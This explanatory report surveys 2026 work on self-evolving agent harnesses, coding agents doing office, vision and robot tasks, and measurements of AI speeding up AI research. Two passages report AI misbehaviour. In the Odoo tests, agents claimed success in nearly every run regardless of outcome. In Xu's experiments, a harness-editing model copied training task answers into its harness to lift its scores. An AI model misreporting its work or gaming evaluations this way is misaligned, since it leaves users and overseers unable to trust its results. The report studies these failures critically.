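A builder could test every edit on new tasks, but small gains take a lot of tasks to confirm. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, derive a rule for this. Suppose a system compares up to K candidates with the current harness in each of T rounds, using m fresh tasks each time. To keep the chance of ever accepting a harmful edit below δ, a candidate must beat the current harness by more than

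√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

With 60 tasks, one candidate per round, five rounds and a 5% risk, this margin is 39 percentage points. Reducing it to five points requires about 3,700 fresh tasks per round.

The rule covers the worst case, and fewer tasks are often enough. Xu's 339 held-out tasks were easily enough to detect Luna's 9-point drop, so a builder could have decided to keep the seed after one comparison at the end. But one such evaluation uses more tokens than all five rounds of editing. Evaluating after every round would use several times as many tokens as the editing.

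The tasks also have to be new each time. Wei and colleagues note that the other systems HarnessBank and Self-Harness reuse tasks when deciding which edits to accept, so the rule's guarantee doesn't apply to them. Small losses can also add up. If each edit can lower the score on older tasks by one point, 50 edits can lower it by 50 points.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Other work from 2026 suggests that they often shrink. Xu cites five papers as evidence that evolving harnesses tend to memorise their training tasks or become too specialised for one benchmark, so their gains fall sharply or vanish elsewhere. One of the five, the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), warns that if the same tasks are used to create an edit, select it and measure the result, adaptation to the test can look like general progress.

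This happened in Xu's early experiments. Sol edited its harness using only GAIA2, with 120 task runs in total, split into batches of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Runs per batch | Rounds of editing | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | 0 | 31.7 | 44.0 |
| 12 | 10 | 55.0 | 47.0 |
| 24 | 5 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| 60 | 2 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
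| 120 | 1 | 40.0 | 43.0 |

With the smallest batches, the score rose by 23 points on training tasks but only 3 on held-out ones. The model had copied the text and answers of training tasks into the harness. With batches of 24, it learned more general things, such as the right format for replies, and the score on held-out tasks rose by 10 points.

More rounds didn't always help. In a similar experiment on Terminal-Bench, a single round with all 120 runs gave the best held-out score, 88.5%, compared with 81.6% for ten rounds. Xu ran most of these versions only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But if each round made the next more productive, ten rounds should have done better than one.

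*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) delays edits to prevent memorisation. A separate optimiser agent studies each attempt and proposes a change, but the system stores these proposals and merges only the patterns that apply across a field. Starting from minimal harnesses in four fields, ReCreate outperformed both human-designed agents and earlier automatic methods on held-out tasks. These tests show generalisation to new tasks within a field, which is easier than generalising to a new field.

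### Improving the harness or the model

The survey by Zhou and colleagues divides changes to a coding agent into three levels. An agent can change its assets, such as memories and tools, its architecture, which includes the harness, or the weights of its model. Deeper changes can affect more decisions, but they are harder to trace and undo. None of the experiments here changed the weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine could eventually rewrite the script that trains its model, but they did not try this because training is expensive.

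A builder can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by testing an old and a new model, each with an old and a new harness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench results, the newer model's advantage appeared only with the improved harness. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the score from 20.0% to 19.0% with the starting harness, but raised it from 50.0% to 59.5% with the improved one.

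Wei and colleagues report that HarnessOpt, a method that edits an agent's harness and skills, raised scores on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work. The small model GPT-5.4-nano rose from 29.9% to 77.6%, and the larger GPT-5.5 from 37.4% to 85.8%. Both gained about 48 points and the larger model stayed about eight points ahead, so the benefits of using HarnessOpt and of using a larger model added up.

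Several studies cited by Xu found that better harnesses help weaker models more, but in Xu's experiment the stronger model in each family gained more. This may be because Xu's models had to write their own harnesses, whereas in the earlier studies a person or a stronger model usually wrote the harness and the weaker model only had to use it. Luna couldn't build a good harness but benefited from one, scoring 8.3 points higher with Codex than with the seed.

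## Working outside programming: what carries over from code

Most results so far come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A general problem solver would also have to process invoices, answer medical questions and do laundry. Coding agents start with an advantage on some of these tasks, because much of the work outside programming can be done at least partly by writing programs.

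### Code as a general medium

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) point out in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* that office work already happens in software such as browsers, spreadsheets and databases. An agent that has only ready-made tools can do only what its builders foresaw. Their example is a banking agent that can read a balance and withdraw, deposit or transfer money, but can't produce a list of last year's fees when a customer wants one. An agent with a shell can explore an unfamiliar system, install a package, or write the missing tool and use the error messages to fix it. People already use coding agents to prepare their taxes and organise their notes. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that any robot may soon be another tool for such agents, though delays and unreliability still limit this.

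Two results from 2024 support the idea that code helps outside programming. CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing Python, had a success rate up to 20% higher on non-coding tasks than agents that send tool requests in a fixed format. A script can loop through a hundred records or pass one tool's output to another, while a fixed request usually makes one call. Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding code to a model's pretraining data improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

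Aryabumi's result is about what a model learns from code, while CodeAct's is about how an agent acts. An agent could benefit from acting through code even if training on code had taught its model only to program.

### A bare computer

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model benefits from a computer with few added tools. Their setup, LLM-in-Sandbox, gives the model a Linux machine with Python, some scientific libraries and internet access. The model has a shell, a file editor and a command for finishing, and can take up to 100 turns. They compared this with the same model answering only in text. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with the sandbox, without extra training.

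| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
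| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Without the smallest model, 32 of the 36 changes are gains. Many are only a point or two, which could be chance on tests of a few hundred questions. The mathematics test had 30 problems, each repeated 16 times, so GPT-5's rise from 87.8% to 97.9% amounts to about three problems.

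The six larger models gained 8.2 points on average in mathematics and lost 0.4 in biomedicine. In mathematics, they spent 43% of their turns on computation, often to check a solution numerically. In biomedicine, they stopped after 6.5 turns on average, the fewest in any domain. Cheng and colleagues think the models failed to make full use of the computer in biomedicine, but multiple-choice medical questions may also give a program little to calculate.

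The gains in following exact instructions have a similar explanation. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The sentences in a model's first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them shared the word "the". The model then wrote a program that tried combinations of phrases and found 363 that met both conditions. Although this is a writing task, a few lines of Python can check both conditions.

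Part of the gain also comes from outside resources. For a chemistry task that gave only the names of compounds, a model installed Java and then OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures. Finding and installing the right tool is a useful skill, but OPSIN's developers had already solved the hard part of the task. In chemistry, 18.4% of turns involved outside resources such as downloads. Cheng and colleagues reworded the test problems to stop models from looking up the answers. Even so, comparing the full sandbox with plain text doesn't separate the benefit of writing programs from the benefit of downloading existing ones.

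On long documents, the sandbox mainly reduced token use. Scores for the six larger models rose by only two points on average, but Qwen3-Coder's token use fell from 103,000 per question to 13,000 because it could search the files instead of reading everything. Most other tasks used more tokens with the sandbox. For example, DeepSeek's token use on chemistry questions rose from 3,600 to 22,000.

The smallest model had the same language, shell and internet connection as the others, yet its mathematics score fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. It took 23.7 turns per task, compared with an average of 12.6 for the larger models. It rarely used those turns to open files, calculate or fetch anything, behaviour that Cheng and colleagues describe as wandering.

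### Training in the sandbox

Cheng and colleagues then trained two of the models by reinforcement learning on questions about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and other texts, none chosen to teach programming. They put each text in the sandbox as files, sometimes among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find what it needed. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same kind of tasks in text alone. The table gives the average score across the six domains, in per cent.

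| Model | Training | Tested in text alone | Tested in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | None | 29.6 | 26.1 |
| | Text | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| | Sandbox | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | None | 28.7 | 34.5 |
| | Text | 30.0 | 34.1 |
| | Sandbox | 29.9 | 36.7 |

The small model gained ten points in the sandbox, which now helped it rather than hindering it. The model also took 7 turns per task instead of 23.7. Qwen3-Coder, which already used the sandbox well, gained much less, and nearly all of its gain came from long documents.

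Some of the improvement remained when the models had no sandbox. The small model's mathematics score rose from 46.0% to 51.0%, and its average across all domains rose by 1.5 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it had learned to organise its reasoning and check its work. After training, phrases such as "let's verify" appeared 37 times per response instead of 20, though a model can write such phrases without checking anything. Training Qwen3-Coder in text alone produced the same gain, so training it with the sandbox had no extra benefit in this setting.

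They also trained the small model in the sandbox on other kinds of task, which provides a newer test of how learning to program affects other skills. Training on software repairs raised its SWE-bench score from 11.2% to 17.4%, but raised its average in the other six domains by only 0.2 points. Training on mathematics problems raised its average in the five domains outside mathematics by 5.9 points. These results come from one small model, which probably solved too few of the repairs to learn much from them.

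### Running a business through code

The sandbox tests consist of separate questions with short answers. Ivanov and colleagues tested longer office tasks by setting up a fictional company in Odoo, business software that keeps sales, stock, manufacturing and staff records in one database. The agent had a shell, a database login and examples of five kinds of record, and had to work out the rest.

In one scenario, a customer needs 40 office chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and a second customer needs 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The company must keep a profit margin of at least 25% and buy as cheaply as possible, without raising its list prices. The agent has to decide how many chairs to take from stock and how many to make, and enter matching sales, manufacturing and purchase orders. A separate program then compares the database with the correct final state.

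Ivanov and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. On easy ones, such as choosing the cheapest vendor or producing an invoice, the agent with Claude reliably scored above 80%. Performance broke down in scenarios with five or more decisions and five or more constraints. At first the plans worked but cost more than necessary, and in the hardest scenarios they no longer met the constraints. GPT-5 planned as well as Claude or better, but it made more mistakes calling Odoo's functions and scored lower.

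Some decline is to be expected, because errors accumulate here as they do when tools call other tools. If an agent gets each decision and each constraint right 95% of the time, independently, it would get everything right 81% of the time with two decisions and two constraints, and 60% of the time with five of each. Constraints that affect one another make the task harder still, because fixing one problem can cause another.

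The mistakes happened at different points between the instruction and the code:

- A policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent understood this, but its program looked for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in the vendors' names, even though the database recorded each vendor's country.
- The agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge in the records, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. They were in the warehouse.
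- An employee's days off had to be consecutive. The agent ignored the rule and split them up.

In nearly every run, the agent reported success whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. If a program misspells a field name, Odoo stops it with an error message, but if the program orders from the wrong vendor, Odoo records the order as usual. The agent therefore keeps working until the errors stop, when the program may still have done the wrong thing. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on code makes this worse, since running without errors and passing tests are usually good signs in programming.

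A builder can make some bad decisions raise exceptions too. A rule that rejects any purchase from a vendor outside the United States would have caught the first mistake. But somebody has to write each rule, and if the agent writes it, the rule may contain the same misunderstanding as the decision it checks, as GPT-4.1's checks did in the linked investment tasks.

Newer models have since replaced both models in this study, so its scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. On SkillsBench's professional tasks, agents with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still passed fewer than half without human-written skills, though those tasks are too different for a direct comparison. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI's videos of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, include formatting legal documents and using the Texas motor vehicle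 department's website. Selected demonstrations don't show how often a model fails or whether it detects its failures. A stronger model should make fewer bad decisions, but business software will still accept the ones it makes.

### Seeing

In Odoo, the agent could at least read the records exactly. With a photograph, it first has to work out what is there.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four questions in a group right on every repeated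 attempt.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception questions than with text, presumably because they were reasoning about something they had misread. The 73% depends on the choice of questions, and this exam concentrates on known weaknesses, since each group started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that the leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent failures on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

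Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so their results don't show whether code would help. An agent can write a program to enlarge part of an image or measure a distance in pixels. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared four pairs of systems on 387 visual tasks, with each model working on its own and in an agent loop. The table shows the number of mistakes of four kinds.

| Mistake | Model alone | In an agent loop | Change |
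|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 | −19% |
| Misread which way something was facing | 117 | 93 | −21% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | −23% |
| Took things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space | 102 | 101 | −1% |

The loop removed about a fifth of the first three kinds of mistake and almost none of the fourth. A closer look or a measurement may show how big an object is, but it won't necessarily correct a mistake about how the scene is arranged in three dimensions. A robot needs to get that arrangement right to pick anything up.

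### Controlling a robot

Roboticists have used language models since at least 2022, when Google's SayCan broke an instruction such as cleaning up a spill into steps like finding a rag and going to the spill. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* describes another approach from that year, called "code as policy", in which the model writes the program that controls the robot. A policy is whatever decides the robot's next action.

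Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this approach in simulation. Each model practises ten household and industrial tasks five times each. It keeps only the notes and code it has written, then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This is close to the bootstrapping in earlier sections, except that the tools have to work in a physical setting.

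In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that the nine models acted by writing and running code, but a separate controller kept the robot balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit and completing 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with a score of 57.5.

Results varied widely between tasks. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. No model put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. The main difficulty was grasping. Whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms without using its fingers.

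### How much the controls matter

A model that writes code for a robot depends heavily on the functions it can call. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. When it ran these tests, no leading model could control a humanoid without such a controller. The controller is part of the seed, and it already contains much of what people would call knowing how to move.

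Better tools can improve results without any change to the model. In a Robocurve experiment that Laurente-Ticong also describes, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, typically taking 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then used Codex to build tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes, and the average cost fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the savings in time and cost are large.

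Agents can also build such tools from their own experience. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes one remedy, a library of helper functions that the system collects automatically from successful runs. Some convert between coordinate systems, and others rule out bad grasps. The system also generates nine candidate programs at once and combines them, so the improvement doesn't come from the library alone.

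Code isn't always the best way to control a robot. GPT-6 Astra can look at camera images and directly choose the positions the gripper should move to. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested this on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. On the harder of two tests, Astra succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose from a list of predefined movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. A fixed list of movements has the same weakness as the banking agent's four tools.

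Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built for robots. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra's lead came mainly from tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where specialised models did better. If the benchmark had included a few more tasks that need precision, Astra might not have come first. It also paused for seconds before each movement, which is too long for most real work.

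Long jobs remain much harder than single movements. Robots' Last Exam, released on November 28, 2026, tests whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, none of nine leading models completed any of the 16 jobs when controlling a robot with a body and two arms. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, which remove most of the limits of a real body, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five. It also did best on short separate tasks, completing 46 of 80. At that rate, it would complete five such tasks in a row only about 6% of the time.

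Progress on robot tasks is fast, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

### Writing a check for the physical world

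A robot that drops a pin raises no exception, just like an agent that orders from the wrong vendor. ENPIRE, a project of Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, has coding agents write the missing checks themselves. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes how it works:

1. People give the agent a few minutes of video showing successful and failed attempts, and some feedback while it sets up the workspace.
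2. The agent writes a program that recognises success. For inserting a pin, the program combines the pin's visible alignment, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force. For closing a cable tie, it compares two camera angles to avoid being fooled by one.
3. The agent also writes a routine that resets the workspace after each attempt.
4. It then works alone, reading research papers, editing the robot's training code and keeping the changes that raise the success rate.

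The trained robots succeeded up to 99% of the time on tasks such as sorting pins into a box. Eight agents, each with its own robot station, shared their results and learned to push a T-shaped block into position in about two hours, while a single agent needed five.

Here the agent not only calls a robot's functions but also uses code to create an automatic test for a physical task. It then improves its solution much as it would improve a program. The approach needs a task that the robot can repeat many times and a result that cameras and sensors can recognise. People still decide what counts as success by choosing the videos.

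Working with real objects adds difficulties that don't show up in code alone. The researchers tried three coding agents on the T-shaped block, and all three solved the task in simulation, but two failed with a real robot. The researchers attributed these failures to friction and other conditions that vary between attempts.

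## Building a better learner: from automated programming to automated AI research

In ENPIRE, coding agents that never learned to insert a pin themselves edited the code that trained a robot to do it. This suggests an indirect route to a general problem solver, in which a system that is good mainly at programming writes a better learning system, which then masters subjects its builder never could. This route produces a new model, whereas agents that rewrite the harness around a frozen model leave its weights unchanged.

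The mathematician I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965. He reasoned that if a machine could outdo people at every intellectual activity, it could also outdo them at designing machines, and so design an even better one. The indirect route can start with a less capable machine, which only has to be good at AI research.

### The argument and its assumptions

1. AI systems take over the programming in AI research. They write training code, run experiments and fix what breaks. This assumes that a computer can check most of that work.
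2. Faster programming leads to better learning methods sooner. This assumes that programming is what holds research back, more than computing power or a shortage of good ideas.
3. A better learner is better at many things, including things outside programming. This assumes that gains on whatever researchers measure carry over to other subjects, and that there are data on those subjects to learn from.
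4. The new model speeds up research again. This assumes that each gain adds more speed than it costs by using up the easy discoveries.

The third assumption has the most history behind it. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it useful. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, measures progress in pretraining by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

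OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which is held out from training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91 (40%), could reason productively in steps. A recent model, at 0.76 (47%), started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The abilities that came with lower loss extend well beyond code, and Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

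Loss doesn't explain all of these abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, and that much of the difference came from a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. This stage works best where a computer can check the answers, so it may help less with tasks like choosing the right vendor or loading a dishwasher.

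### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides this route into stages. The model it published in December 2025 uses these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing its whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all of the company's AI research, making its human researchers unnecessary |
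| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder makes experiments faster to carry out, but people still choose most of them. To reach the second milestone, AI also has to acquire what the group calls research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile experiments and learn from their results.

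The first three definitions concern only AI research. A system could meet all three and still be poor at medicine or law, though it might be able to build one that isn't. Getting from the researcher milestones to the last two therefore depends on the third assumption.

### What outsiders have measured

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team studied scores for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks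 into one score.

| Finding | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores, including unreleased models |
| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast (perhaps 1.3 to 3 times) | METR's judgement of all the evidence |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR's tentative judgement |
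| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls of employees |

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models didn't cause the acceleration. But Lorica reports that the size of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence.

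It is harder to check what caused the acceleration than to check that it happened, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

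The cause of a speed-up matters because people can make progress faster by finding a good new method, even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier speed-up in AI capabilities, which came when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power to reason before answering. One of its four measures, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code, showed no speed-up.

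METR's interviewees said that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. By that account, Anthropic has not reached the AI Futures Project's second milestone. This assistance is also weaker than bootstrapping in which a system improves its successor on its own, because people still choose the direction of most of the work.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)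 considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed their early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the securities filing for its stock-market debut, that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended S-1 on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

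### Faster pretraining at OpenAI

OpenAI's loss figures show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

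OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The timing fits this account. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that. If it then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research to much larger training runs, loss would have dropped suddenly without any help from AI. OpenAI's next few figures will help show whether this was a one-off release of delayed progress, which should fade within a few models, or a real feedback loop, which should keep going.

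The measurement may also exaggerate the contrast. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the progress before 2026 would look smaller than it was. The held-out set is also small.

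That flat early stretch shows that loss misses much of what a model can do. The loss figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little, although the later model could do far more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and made the same point about reinforcement learning. Judging whether a developer has built a better learner requires measuring both stages.

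### The bottleneck arithmetic

The second step of the argument assumed that programming is what holds research back. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so research speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times

If coding is half the work of research, research would be only twice as fast even if coding took no time. If AI did 90% of the work ten times as fast, research would be about 5.3 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, no matter how fast it did that part.

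This is why figures about code are not very informative on their own. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good as before, this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. In one common economic model, where research output depends equally on coding and everything else, eight times the code with nothing else changed gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

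The same figure is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half the time, researchers would produce only twice as much code even if coding became instant. They produced eight times as much, so they must be using code differently, for instance by trying more variations instead of thinking longer about which to try. It is less clear whether that produces better research. One reader who replied to Kwa said that faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

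METR (2026) found that in early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers take 19% longer to finish their tasks (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI now, but its later data are weak because of who chose to take part.

### Experiments need computing power

Researchers also have to wait for experiments. A model that writes training code in a minute can shorten a week-long training run only by making the run more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

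Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by AI, and research compute is the computing power used for experiments. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55). Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles.

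Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. Counting that growth separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. This doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because research compute, which is used for experiments, is a separate input. If Anthropic bought the compute because its researchers had become more productive, AI still indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. But the distinction matters for whether the process can continue, because a company can't keep multiplying its research compute as easily as it can copy a program.

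Cotra works in the other direction, from the observed doubling to the labour it would require. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms accounted for half of the earlier growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they accounted for two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, so labour has to rise by the square of that range, which is four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries are also being used up faster, she raises the estimate to about ten times.

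That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match is only weak evidence for either number, since one comes from casual polls and the other from a chain of rough assumptions. If Tadepalli is right about compute, the labour required is also much smaller.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

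### Choosing the right experiment

If AI only makes ideas easier to test, progress will still depend on who chooses which ideas to test. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded improvements.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models work alone, with up to $10,000 each, on a version from March 2026 that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that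 about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and there are stronger models now. But the test isolates what a model contributes when nobody tells it what to try, which the Anthropic figures don't.

Pachocki replies that mathematics looked similar until recently. Once OpenAI moved to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to long-standing questions came out one after another. Deep learning also has a history of simple ideas that researchers missed for years, so a model might find many of them quickly. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments, which weakens the comparison. A model can check a proof without running anything on thousands of processors, but a training method that works at small scale may fail at large scale, and testing it there is expensive.

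### Do the gains compound?

The fourth assumption concerns diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of a model's capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 1.3/1.5, or about 87%, of the time of the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until some other resource runs out. If research becomes only 1.2 times as fast, each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is helping at every step.

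METR's finding that the pace doubled can't show which case applies, because it compares only two periods, and it takes several to show whether the pace keeps rising. METR (2026) also points out that capability trends lag behind the research, since they become visible only once the research has gone into a finished model.

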